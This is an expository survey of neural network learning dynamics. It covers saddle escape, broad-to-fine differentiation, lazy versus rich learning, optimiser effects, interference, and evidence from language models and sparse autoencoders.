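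The early layers can have a rank above one. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle, with targets that alternate between 1 and −1, and gave them to a network with three layers of weights. If every layer has rank one, the highest possible escape speed is 0.41. A solution whose first layer has rank two and uses four hidden neurons has an escape speed of 0.5. In their simulations, wider networks were more likely to reach this solution.

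Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer network on MNIST. After the first saddle, one large singular value appeared in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second appeared towards the end of training. They conjecture that each later saddle raises the network's bottleneck rank, which is the width of the narrowest layer through which a network could compute the same function. They haven't proved this, or that gradient descent always takes the fastest way out of the first saddle.

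Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, work out how long the first plateau lasts when the hidden units are smooth, such as tanh units. They prove a scaling law for this escape time in networks with one output, where the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the remaining layers start at an ordinary size.

| Layers with small starting weights | Escape time |
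|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ |
| 2 | (1/Γ) · ln(1/ε) |
| 3 or more | (1/Γ) · 1/ε^(r−2) |

When three layers start with small weights, making those weights ten times smaller makes the plateau ten times longer. With four such layers, the same change makes it a hundred times longer. The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality.

Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs taken one at a time. To compute it, we multiply each input vector by its target, average the results, and take the length of the average. The formula applies only when Γ is above zero, which rules out exclusive or with inputs coded as −1 and 1, because neither input alone helps predict the answer. Rawal and DeWeese checked the formula on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They set the constant from a single condition, and the escape times they predicted for the others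 closely matched the measured ones.

The targets in this study combined several nonlinear features, each depending on a different direction in the input. As the network escapes the plateau, all the features contribute to a single direction of growth, in proportions that the data fix in advance, so the network begins to learn them together rather than one at a time. Two features can partly cancel each other in this direction, which lengthens the plateau although neither feature has become weaker.

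### Why more effective units does not mean finer categories

The number of effective units describes how complicated a network's function is, while progressive differentiation concerns which inputs have different hidden patterns and the order in which those differences appear. The two correspond fairly well in the linear network with four items, but even there the match isn't exact. The first effective unit represents the all-items mode, which doesn't separate any of the items, and the last two units appear at the same time because their singular values are equal.

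The match depends on the data. In Rogers and McClelland's eight-item dataset, the fourth contrast separates red items from yellow ones. A linear network becomes more complex when it adds this contrast, but the new distinction applies across the birds, fish and flowers rather than subdividing a single category.

A network can also make many distinctions with one unit. Suppose a linear network has a single output, the typical body weight of each animal. One effective unit is then enough for any number of animals. Their hidden patterns all lie along one line, and the distances between them grow in proportion from the start, so heavy and light animals don't separate before the finer differences within each group appear. In Rawal and DeWeese's similar result, one escape from a saddle starts the network learning several features of the task.

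A network can learn in steps even when no contrast in the data is stronger than another. Zhang and colleagues gave their simplified attention layer a task in which all the relevant singular values were equal. Equal singular values remove the plateaus between modes in a linear network, but the attention layer still learned in steps because its heads had started from different random weights. Steps in the loss of a network with attention are therefore not good evidence that its training data are hierarchical, or that it learned the broad distinctions first.

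## When does differentiation in stages fail to appear?

A network can learn hierarchical data without going through stages. The exact solution for linear networks assumes small, balanced starting weights, modes of clearly different strengths, plain gradient descent, and training that mixes all the items. Changing one of these assumptions can blur the stages, remove them, or make the network finish learning fine distinctions before broad ones.

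### Large or unbalanced starting weights

In the linear network, the first layer carries each mode with strength c and the second with strength d. The equations for c and d share the factor s − cd, and as a result d² − c² keeps its starting value throughout training. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, call this constant λ and solve the learning equations for networks in which it is the same for every mode. If the starting weights are also aligned with the modes, the strength a = cd obeys

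τ da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) · (s − a)

When λ is zero, this reduces to the earlier equation, in which a weak mode grows slowly because a is small. When |λ| is large, the square root stays close to |λ| whatever the value of a, and the solution approaches a = s(1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ)). At any moment, every mode has then reached the same fraction of its final strength, as in a network without a hidden layer.

In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain the absence of stages by the feedback between layers. If one layer has much larger weights than the other, the layer with smaller weights learns quickly, while the other gets almost no error signal and barely changes. The two layers no longer speed up each other's learning, so the growth of their weights doesn't compound.

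Researchers call learning "rich" when it reshapes the hidden representations to suit the task, and "lazy" when it fits the task while leaving them almost unchanged. Here is the four-item network of canary, salmon, oak and rose for five values of λ, with every mode starting at a strength of 0.001.

| λ | Animal–plant mode half learned (in τ) | Bird–fish mode half learned (in τ) | Final distance from canary to oak, divided by canary to salmon | New fact about the canary extended to the salmon |
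|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 2.15 | 3.45 | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 1.41 | 0.66 |

At λ = −20 the input weights start large. The four items begin equally far apart in the hidden layer and stay that way, because nearly all the learning happens in the output weights. The hidden layer therefore represents almost none of the hierarchy, and the network doesn't generalize a new fact about the canary to the salmon.

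At λ = 20 the output weights start large and the hidden patterns start close to zero. The hidden patterns develop a clearer hierarchy than the balanced network's, but all the distances between them grow in proportion from the start, so the broad groups don't separate first. A network can therefore develop a hierarchical similarity table without going through stages in training.

Dominé and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they trained networks on a similar hierarchical dataset. The layer that started with large weights became task-agnostic, while the one with small initial weights became task-specific. New features also spread along the hierarchy when λ was zero or positive, but not when it was clearly negative.

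If the starting weights aren't aligned, the network's shape also matters. In a network with more outputs than inputs, large output weights may not cover all the combinations of properties that the task needs. Dominé and colleagues found that such a network first learns lazily, fitting what it can, and then aligns its large weights with the task in a delayed rich phase. They also expect the symmetry between positive and negative λ to break down in nonlinear networks, where large output weights can produce rapid rich learning.

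When both layers start with large random weights, every item has a distinctive pattern before training begins. The output weights can use those arbitrary differences, so the hidden layer does not need to reorganise. Saxe and colleagues trained four networks with 32 hidden units on the four-item data. Two started from tiny weights and finished with nearly identical similarity tables. The other two, whose starting weights were 5,000 times larger, learned the same outputs but had different tables.

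The final representation depends on the balance between layers as well as the size of the initial weights. Dominé and colleagues prove that a linear network with balanced layers (λ = 0) ends with a task-specific representation even if its weights start large. Large random weights are very unlikely to have this balance.

### Categories too weak to stand out

Even with ideal starting weights, a network can fail to represent a category because too few items or properties belong to it. Saxe and colleagues worked out how strong a category has to be. They considered N_o items and N_f properties, with a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties. Each of these items has each of these properties with probability p. Everywhere else in the table, a property is present with a lower probability q. The category's coherence is

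C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f), where SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the category's extra properties with the random variation in the background. For example, it equals 1 if p is 0.6 and q is 0.2.

Chance coincidences in a large table also produce modes, and a weak category cannot be distinguished from them. In the limit of a very large table, none of the network's modes align with the category if C is 1 or less. A network with enough hidden units can still learn each item's properties individually, but no direction in its hidden layer represents the category.

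If a category has 40 of the 1,000 items and 40 of the 1,600 properties, and the SNR is 1, C is 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26. Saxe and colleagues say that a network can easily learn such a category, but their formula suggests that it learns a rough version. The table shows the predicted correlation between the category's true list of properties and the list in the closest mode.

| Items and properties in the category | Coherence C | Correlation with the true property list |
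|---|---|---|
| 35 of each | 0.97 | 0 |
| 40 of each | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| 60 of each | 2.85 | 0.78 |
| 80 of each | 5.06 | 0.88 |

Doubling the number of items makes up for halving the number of properties. The strength of each association has a larger effect, because the difference p − q is squared.

Like noise, hidden units that respond too similarly at the start of training can hide a target. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies parity tasks, where the target is the product of k of the D inputs, each either −1 or 1. Roughly k hidden units can compute the answer once the network has found the right inputs. But if the units start out too similar, the gradient is too close to zero to measure, whichever inputs are the right ones, so the first layer never begins to change.

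Singh and colleagues measure the variety of the hidden units' responses by R, the number of independent directions needed to approximate them. For networks with no negative starting weights, they find that the number of examples times R has to reach about D^(k−1), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With three relevant inputs (k) out of 100 (D), the product has to reach about 10,000, so a layer with twice the variety needs about half as many examples. The initial similarity among hidden patterns that makes staged learning possible on the plants and animals can therefore prevent learning altogether on a parity task, at least in their deliberately simplified model of training.

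### Data without a hierarchy

A linear network with small starting weights learns strong contrasts before weak ones on any dataset, but whether this looks like progressive differentiation depends on what the contrasts are.

When clusters are flat, with none nested inside another, the network differentiates items at only two levels, first by cluster and then individually. Suppose nine items fall into clusters of four, three and two, and items from different clusters have nothing in common. If two members of a cluster are half as similar to each other as an item is to itself, the squared singular values for the three clusters are proportional to 2.5, 2 and 1.5. On the same scale, every contrast within a cluster has a value of 0.5. The network therefore learns the clusters from largest to smallest, then the differences between individual items. Saxe and colleagues prove that, in their model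 of such data, what a cluster's members share always has a larger singular value than what distinguishes them.

Items can also form a ring, like the months of the year, with each item most similar to its neighbours. The modes are then waves around the ring. The strongest waves rise and fall once around the ring, so they separate items on opposite sides. Two of these waves are equally strong, and learning them together arranges the hidden patterns in a circle. In the 20-item ring that Saxe and colleagues simulated, waves with two cycles are about two thirds as strong as those with one, and waves with three cycles are about half as strong.

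When the items form a ring, the network still learns broad distinctions before fine ones, but the items never split into separate categories. Neighbouring items stay close together and move apart only gradually.

Some properties cut across a hierarchy, as sex does among animals. Adding one such property can reorganise the representation of items that don't have it. Saxe and colleagues gave the canary and the rose in the four-item dataset an extra property, such as being brightly coloured. The animal–plant mode keeps its singular value of 1.73, but the bird–fish and tree–flower modes disappear. Two new modes replace them. One separates the canary and rose from the salmon and oak (singular value 1.36), and the other separates the canary and oak from the salmon and rose (singular value 1).

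The salmon's own properties haven't changed, yet the network now groups it with the oak on one contrast and with the rose on another. A single new property has this large an effect because the bird–fish and tree–flower modes had equal singular values. Any mixture of the two modes would have described the original data equally well, and the new property determines which mixture the network learns.

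Modes of nearly equal strength also blur the stages. If two modes have singular values of 1 and 0.95 and both start at a strength of 0.001, they reach half strength at 3.45τ and 3.61τ. Each takes about 2τ to rise, so the two rises overlap almost completely. Smaller starting weights lengthen the gap between the half-strength times, but only slightly. The starting strength would have to be about 10⁻³³ for the gap to be as long as the rise.

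A network can learn equally strong targets at different times if some inputs are more common than others. Nam and colleagues describe parity tasks with equal targets but very different frequencies, on which a small nonlinear network learned the frequent tasks first. In their linear model, the growth rate depends on the target's strength multiplied by the average squared size of the input feature, which is small for rare features. A network can therefore learn a narrow distinction early simply because it comes up often.

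### Optimisers that change the order

All these results assume gradient descent, under which stronger modes have larger gradients and so grow faster. Many modern networks use other optimisers, some of which remove this advantage.

Muon, which its developers introduced in 2024, treats the gradient for each table of weights as a whole. It finds the gradient's singular value decomposition, at least approximately, and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1 before taking a step. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified version that does this exactly and has no momentum, which means that it doesn't carry over part of the previous steps. In a linear network that starts from almost nothing with aligned weights, every mode's strength then follows

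a(t) = min(t², s)

with time in units that depend on the step size. All the modes grow together until each reaches its singular value, so the weakest mode finishes first. This is what happens in the four-item network:

| Time | All-items strength | Animal–plant strength | Bird–fish strength | Distance, canary to oak | Distance, canary to salmon | Output for "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
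| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.07 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | −0.26 |
| 1.32 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.41 | −0.09 |
| 1.63 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.41 | 0.00 |

Until time 1, the canary is equally far from the salmon and the oak. The hierarchy appears only afterwards, when the canary has stopped moving away from the salmon but is still moving away from the oak. The false prediction that salmon can fly also changes direction. Because the bird–fish mode is no longer learned late, the output falls below zero before it recovers. The final distances are the same as under gradient descent, so the optimiser can't be identified from the trained network.

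Dragutinović and colleagues extend the theory to a simplified attention layer. All the layer's heads grow at the same rate under simplified Muon, so the head-by-head steps seen under gradient descent also disappear.

The researchers also compared the optimisers in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, they trained a convolutional network to classify handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in each image whose position identified the correct digit. When tested on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained by gradient descent on small batches mostly classified by the digit, while the one trained with Muon came to classify by the pixel more often. Gradient descent also did better on images with no such pixel, but Muon did better on them when the pixel had been brighter in training. Gradient descent favours the stronger feature, even when it is not the useful one.

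In another experiment, a linear network received four numbers in seven codes and produced answers through seven output layers. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and output layer. With gradient descent, the network found a solution that also worked for the other 35, whereas with simplified Muon it fitted the 14 perfectly but failed on the rest. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of gradual learning. Under gradient descent, a hidden pathway that serves many combinations gets more error signals and outgrows the specialised ones.

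Their evidence from transformers is more fragile. A small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. It could then also count in steps of −2 if it had been trained with gradient descent, but not if it had been trained with Muon. But the gradient-descent version lost this ability when the researchers added the feedforward layers or the normalisation of standard transformers, or when they switched to the usual error measure for classification.

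Adam, long the default optimiser for deep networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This also speeds up learning in weights with small gradients, but Adam adjusts individual weights rather than modes, so no one has derived how the modes of a general linear network grow under it. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that a common simplification of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, behaves exactly like simplified Muon in a linear network with a single chain of weights for each input. In their counting task, networks trained with Adam also failed to generalise. The researchers conclude that Adam, too, loses gradient descent's tendency to learn simple solutions first.

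Learning all modes at once can improve generalisation when some classes or groups are much rarer than others. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) studies such data. The strongest modes correspond to the majority, so gradient descent learns the minority late. Equal growth rates make learning more balanced, and networks trained with Muon generalised better. Adam's results were only slightly worse than Muon's, and sometimes better.

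### Training on one set and then another

Gradual differentiation also depends on mixing the items during training, which the averaged equations assume. If the network instead learns one set of items before training on another, training on the second set can overwrite what it learned from the first, an effect psychologists call catastrophic interference.

Suppose we train the four-item network on the canary alone, changing only the output weights, until one of the canary's outputs has risen by 1. The same output for any other item then rises by exactly the amount that a new fact about the canary would generalise to that item. Generalisation and interference are therefore the same effect, which helps when the other item shares the property and does harm when it doesn't. With small, balanced starting weights, the effect on the salmon is stronger midway through training, when the canary and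 salmon still have similar patterns, than at the end.

With mixed training, the next presentation of the salmon repairs most of the damage, and the repeated conflict slowly pushes the two patterns apart. When the salmon never appears, nothing opposes the change or pushes the patterns apart.

In *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly trained Rumelhart's network on plants and animals, then introduced a penguin, which is a bird but swims instead of flying. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned the new facts quickly but lost much of what it knew about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the familiar items, the network learned more slowly but forgot little. They proposed that the hippocampus replays new experiences to the cortex in between others, so that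 the cortex gets mixed training even when the experiences themselves come in blocks.

With λ at −20, training on the canary hardly affects what the network has learned about the salmon, because their hidden patterns have almost nothing in common. But if a later task gives the same inputs new targets, training on it can overwrite earlier knowledge even when learning is lazy. Dominé and colleagues show that this can happen at any value of λ.

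Balanced weights can also prevent relearning. If every target changes sign, each mode has to go from s to −s. When the weights are balanced (λ = 0), c and d shrink to zero together, and the network approaches a saddle point where learning almost stops. When λ isn't zero, one of the two is still nonzero as the other crosses zero, so the network can learn the reversed task.

A network can sometimes learn a new item without slow, mixed training. Saxe and colleagues consider adding an input unit for the item and training only the weights from that unit to the hidden layer. Since no other item uses these weights, even large changes to them can't disturb existing knowledge. If we teach the trained four-item network only that a new creature can move, it groups the creature with the animals, and its outputs become 0.79 for "grow", 0.50 each for "fly" and "swim", and −0.21 for "roots".

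Learning is also faster because the output weights are already organised. For an item just like the canary, the bird–fish contribution to the outputs reaches half its final size by 0.69τ, whereas the original network took 3.45τ to learn half of that mode. There is no plateau because the error passes back through strong weights from the first step.

This works only if the existing output weights can already produce the new item's combination of properties. An ostrich grows and moves but neither flies nor swims, and no hidden pattern in the four-item network produces those outputs. The closest possible outputs are 0.86 for growing, 0.76 for moving, and 0.38 each for flying and swimming. To get closer, the network has to change weights that also affect the canary and the salmon, and it can do that without disrupting their outputs only if they stay in the training data.

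## Do language models learn broad distinctions before fine ones?

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. This task resembles the one Rumelhart gave his network, although the language model isn't given a list of properties. A context such as "a canary can" works like an item, and the words that can follow it, such as "grow", "move" and "fly", work like the item's properties. "Grow" and "move" can also follow "a salmon can", but "fly" rarely does.

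Language models differ from Rumelhart's network in two ways. Each training example gives only one next word, so the model is trained on the range of possible continuations only if the context recurs. Different contexts can also share words. "A canary can" and "a salmon can" have two of their three words in common, whereas Rumelhart's network had separate input units for canary and salmon.

### A table of possible next words

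*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) represents a training text as a table with one column for each context and one row for each word. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise.

How often each word follows can be ignored because training with the usual error measure, cross-entropy, eventually makes the difference between possible and impossible next words much larger than the differences among possible ones. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The model gives every word a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so a word's probability would be exactly zero only if its score were infinitely far below the others. The gap in scores between possible and impossible words therefore keeps growing for as long as training continues, while the gaps among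 possible words settle at finite values.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis then centre the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the four-item example, we can treat the canary, salmon, oak and rose as contexts and their seven properties as next words. Centring then changes each 1 to 0.57 and each 0 to −0.43. The singular values of the animal–plant, bird–fish and tree–flower modes stay at 1.73, 1 and 1, but that of the all-items mode falls from 2.65 to 1.36, so the animal–plant mode becomes the strongest.

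Zhao and Thrampoulidis computed the singular value decomposition of the centred table for a small set of sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The first mode separated animals from plants, and the second separated mammals from other animals.

One way to predict the order of learning is to idealise the model so that each context has a vector that training can move freely, as if the context had its own input unit. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, this is the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, so a mode with singular value σ appears at a time proportional to 1/σ if the vectors start small and aligned with the modes. Nobody has derived the timing for cross-entropy, under which the modes affect one another. In cross-entropy simulations, the modes still grew in the same order, though their strengths never levelled off.

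A real transformer computes the vectors for all contexts with the same weights, so changing one vector affects others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore also trained a two-layer transformer on the organism sentences. By epoch 20 it had learned which contexts any animal could complete and which contexts any plant could complete. It learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. This agrees with the theory, but the dataset is nearly as small and tidy as Rumelhart's.

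In another experiment, they tested a case where the theory predicts that a network won't learn the broadest contrast first. They trained a convolutional network on two common classes of handwritten digits, with 100 images each, and two rare classes, with 10 each. The relative singular values are 3.16 for the contrast between the two common classes, 2.35 for the contrast between common and rare classes, and 1 for the contrast between the two rare classes. The theory therefore predicts that the network will tell the common classes apart before it separates common from rare, even though the second contrast involves all four classes. As predicted, by step 13 the network classified both common classes correctly but still misclassified the rare ones, and by step 55 it confused only the two rare classes with each other.

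Real text is harder to interpret. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built centred tables from children's stories and from Wikipedia articles, using 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts for each. Single modes mostly had no recognisable meaning, but combinations of the strongest ones did. In the stories, words on the positive side of the first two modes were verbs, the third mode separated past from present tense, and the fifth picked out "-ing" forms. If models learn the modes in order of strength, they should learn what a verb is before they learn tenses. This prediction comes from analysing the table, and the researchers didn't test it by watching a model learn. They also found meaningful groups of words in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but they examined it only after training. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also traces hierarchical structure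 in language models to the statistics of which words occur together.

### Groups within groups in an artificial grammar

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, followed a transformer through training on an invented language. Every sentence had a word from each of four 40-word categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. N, P and Q each split into two middle categories of 20 words, and P and Q split again into local categories of 10. The subdivisions had to match, so a word from the local category P11 could only precede a word from Q11. An extra word at the beginning or end of each sentence kept the model from relying on fixed positions.

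The tiny transformer had one layer, one attention head and four numbers to represent each word. Wang and colleagues saved it every 1,000 steps and plotted its vectors for the P and Q words. By step 24,000 the vectors had separated into P and Q, with no visible groups inside either. The middle categories had appeared by step 69,000 and the local ones by step 134,000.

These times come from one run, and the researchers read them off a two-dimensional plot. To check the order, they trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the correct global, middle and local category for the last word. The probability of the global category approached 1 first, then that of the middle one, then that of the local one. Part of this order is unavoidable because all the Q11 words are also Q words, so the probability of Q can never be lower than that of Q11. But if a model learned the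 local categories directly, the three curves would rise together, so the gaps between them are the evidence that broad distinctions are learned first.

The models' mistakes are stronger evidence. After 15,000 steps, one model made an error like "salmon can fly": in a place where only the ten Q11 words were correct, it ranked all 40 Q words above every other word. It ranked some of the wrong Q words above some of the right ones, although it had never seen the wrong ones there, but it never confused Q words with N or P words.

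Zhao and Thrampoulidis's idealised theory doesn't explain this result. The contexts that precede Q11, Q12, Q21 and Q22 words have no next word in common, so nothing in the table of possible next words favours learning Q as a whole first. But all of these contexts contain an M, an N and a P word, and the ones before Q11 and Q12 words contain a word from the same half of N. Unlike a model with a free vector for each context, a transformer produces similar hidden patterns for similar inputs. Rubruck and colleagues found a related effect in image networks, which learned the average answer first when their images overlapped.

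### Structure that appears early and then fades

Long contexts rarely occur twice in real text, so each usually appears in training with only one next word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this situation in *Structure Before Collapse* by training transformers on artificial languages in which every input has exactly one correct answer.

In the simplest language, each input is an ID number, a shade of a colour and a type of shape. For example, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the answer "red circle". There are 800 inputs and eight answers, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Each answer has its own output unit, so the targets don't encode that a red circle is more like a red square than like a blue star.

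Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the models' hidden patterns were for each pair of inputs, then correlated these similarities with two ideal tables. In the semantic table, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share. In the label table, it is 1 if they have the same answer and 0 if they don't. The correlation with the semantic table rose within the first few dozen epochs, coming close to 1 in some models, and then declined. The correlation with the label table kept rising until training ended at epoch 10,000. The early rise in the semantic correlation also appeared when they compared only inputs with different answers, so it wasn't just caused by red circles clustering with other red circles. They trained the models with Adam, so this early structure doesn't require plain gradient descent.

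The semantic structure probably appears because the inputs share words. If the shades are equally common, "dark red" occurs in about 133 of the 800 inputs, while each ID occurs in one. Weight changes for "dark red" therefore accumulate much faster and affect red circles and red squares alike. Zhao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a much simpler model that adds up a vector for each input word and scales the sum to a fixed length. They proved that, under certain conditions, this model's first training step moves the similarities towards the semantic table.

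Continued training erases the structure because every wrong answer counts as equally wrong. Once the model answers everything correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident. If the patterns for red circles and red squares are close together, "red square" is the most likely wrong answer for a red circle. The remaining error then pushes those two patterns apart more strongly than other pairs. This continues until the patterns for all eight answers are equally far apart and no wrong answer is more likely than any other, which researchers call neural collapse.

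The four-item network showed a milder form of the same effect: its distances reflected the hierarchy less sharply at the end of training than midway through. The hierarchy never disappeared, because canaries and salmon share a target that oaks lack. When each answer has its own label, no shared target preserves the grouping.

The semantic structure does not always disappear. The simple model kept it when the researchers removed the fixed length. In a second language, with sentence-like inputs and some categories much more common than others, the semantic structure weakened, but the label table did not completely replace it. In a third language, with nested phrases, transformers that represented each word with only 8 or 16 numbers kept more of the semantic structure than wider ones. Earlier layers also tended to keep more of it than the last layer.

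It isn't clear how far this process goes in large language models. Zhao and colleagues trained their transformers on the same examples thousands of times, whereas large models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. That text also includes many short contexts that several different words can follow, and these could preserve the similarities that unique contexts would erase. Zhao and colleagues leave both possibilities to future experiments.

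### From single words to concepts in large models

Studies of large pretrained models describe what seems to be the opposite order, from the specific to the general. They rely on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a language model's hidden patterns. A sparse autoencoder has many more hidden units, called features, than there are numbers in the pattern, but it can use only a few at a time. Researchers hope that this will make each feature stand for something recognisable, and they read the passages that activate it most to find out what that is.

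In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 1.8 billion weights, trained mainly on English and Japanese text. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of six checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Each autoencoder reconstructed patterns from the model's middle layer, using 32 of its 32,768 features for each pattern.

At step 100, most features responded to apparently random fragments in both English and Japanese. By step 10,000, many responded to a single word, such as "known" in English or the Japanese word for "equipment". By the end of training, at step 988,240, more features responded to ideas in both languages, such as the definition of a term or the smell and colour of a substance. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learns words before concepts, and each language before the links between them. They classified the language of every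 feature automatically, but judged by hand whether a feature represented a word or a concept, for only 100 features at each checkpoint.

Because these autoencoders are separate, a feature at one checkpoint has no definite counterpart at the next. A crosscoder solves this by reconstructing the hidden patterns of several checkpoints from one shared set of features. It has separate weights for each checkpoint, so a feature can matter at one and be almost absent at another.

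In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to three models with about a billion weights each. They focused on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated how that effect was divided among the checkpoints. Here are some features of Pythia-1B, with each checkpoint labelled by the amount of text the model had been trained on.

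| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for grammatical classes replaced features for particular words and endings. In BLOOM-1B, which was trained on many languages, features shared across languages also replaced some single-language features. But a feature for the idea of a boss already worked in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi at the earliest of the three checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages even at the end, and most of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation.

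The table shows that this feature began to affect verb agreement only after 4 billion tokens, but Pythia may have learned to recognise prepositions earlier. By 4 billion tokens the model was already choosing the right verb more than 90 percent of the time, and its internal features went on changing long after accuracy had levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues warn that early checkpoints are hard to interpret and that their labels for features are partly subjective.

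*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between behaviour and representation. Pythia models began to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", by about 100 million tokens, but their word vectors began to settle only after a billion. The researchers interpret this as grammar coming before meaning. However, they measured "meaning" by how close a word's vector was to its final position, which shows when the vector stopped moving, not when the model learned what the word means.

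### Do the two orders conflict?

A network can learn broad distinctions between inputs before fine ones, even if its features respond to concrete things first and abstract things later. These two orders are compatible because a feature for one word doesn't always mark a fine distinction between inputs.

A model that predicts the next word from the last word alone treats every context ending in "known" the same way, whether the text is about a plant or a politician. This sorting is coarse, but it requires only a feature for the word "known". To sort contexts more finely, the model has to combine "known" with earlier words, and it may then develop features for meanings that many different phrases can express. If it does, its sorting of contexts becomes finer as its features become more abstract.

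There is evidence that language models start with broad distinctions. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* in which models' predictions first followed the overall frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of triples. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) extended this to larger combinations in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They trained a small transformer to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial copies of the text that preserved only interactions among limited numbers of words. Its error on the copies with the simplest interactions stopped falling after about 60 epochs, while its error on copies with more complex interactions kept falling.

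The choice of tool also affects which distinctions researchers find. Inaba and colleagues' sparse autoencoder uses 32 of its 32,768 features at a time, so the average feature is active for about one word in a thousand. The contrast between nouns and verbs applies to a large share of all words, so a sparse autoencoder is likely to spread it across many narrow features. Researchers could then miss a broad distinction that would be obvious in a table of distances.

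Language models also differ from Rumelhart's network in their initial representations. There, all the items began with nearly the same hidden pattern, and learning had to separate them. The words in a language model usually begin as different random vectors. Later layers receive these vectors almost directly and rescale them, so small starting weights don't make the words alike. Learning therefore also has to make the representations of words with similar uses more alike, as when "cat" and its Japanese equivalent come to share a feature. This resembles the merging of strings in van Rossem and Saxe's parity task.

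The two sets of findings are compatible, but the studies of large models don't confirm that broad distinctions come first, because none of them measured the order in which distinctions appear. A direct test would measure the distances between nested groups (such as nouns and verbs, animals and plants, and birds and fish) at successive training checkpoints of a large model. For now, the best evidence for broad-to-fine learning in transformers comes from artificial languages and very small models.

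There is better evidence that large models learn in a consistent order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, reached fixed levels of accuracy on a set of tasks. The average correlation between the orders was 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. The models mostly learned tasks that combine several skills after the tasks for the separate skills. This order, from parts to wholes, is also different from learning broad distinctions before fine ones.

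### The case for studying training

Most interpretability researchers study what computation a finished model performs. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should also study how and why training produced that computation, since an answer could apply to every model trained in the same way. Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training finishes, correcting training when it is going wrong, and designing training to produce a desired property from the start.

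One of their examples is neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, such as one kind of animal. Studying these neurons looked like a good way to understand the classifiers. Later work found that networks performed worse when forced to have more of them, and that the neurons were largely left over from early training. Someone who looked only at the final network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it works.

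Studying training also lets researchers test whether a representation leads to an ability. Biderman and colleagues describe a study of language models that suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax. The researchers changed when this representation developed and found that the models' later improvement in grammar depended on it. Examining only the final weights could have shown that the model had both the representation and the ability, but not that one led to the other.

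Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking features even from a language model with random weights. Readable features at a checkpoint are therefore weak evidence of learning unless researchers compare them with features from the untrained model. Inaba and colleagues' first checkpoint, at step 10, is nearly untrained, and they found few interpretable features there.

The main objection to this programme is that developers can test and correct a finished model without knowing how training shaped it, and they have to do so before releasing it. Biderman and colleagues accept that such corrections are often necessary, but point out that they can be brittle. For example, further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. Studying training also requires saved checkpoints, which is why so many of these studies use Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have published theirs.

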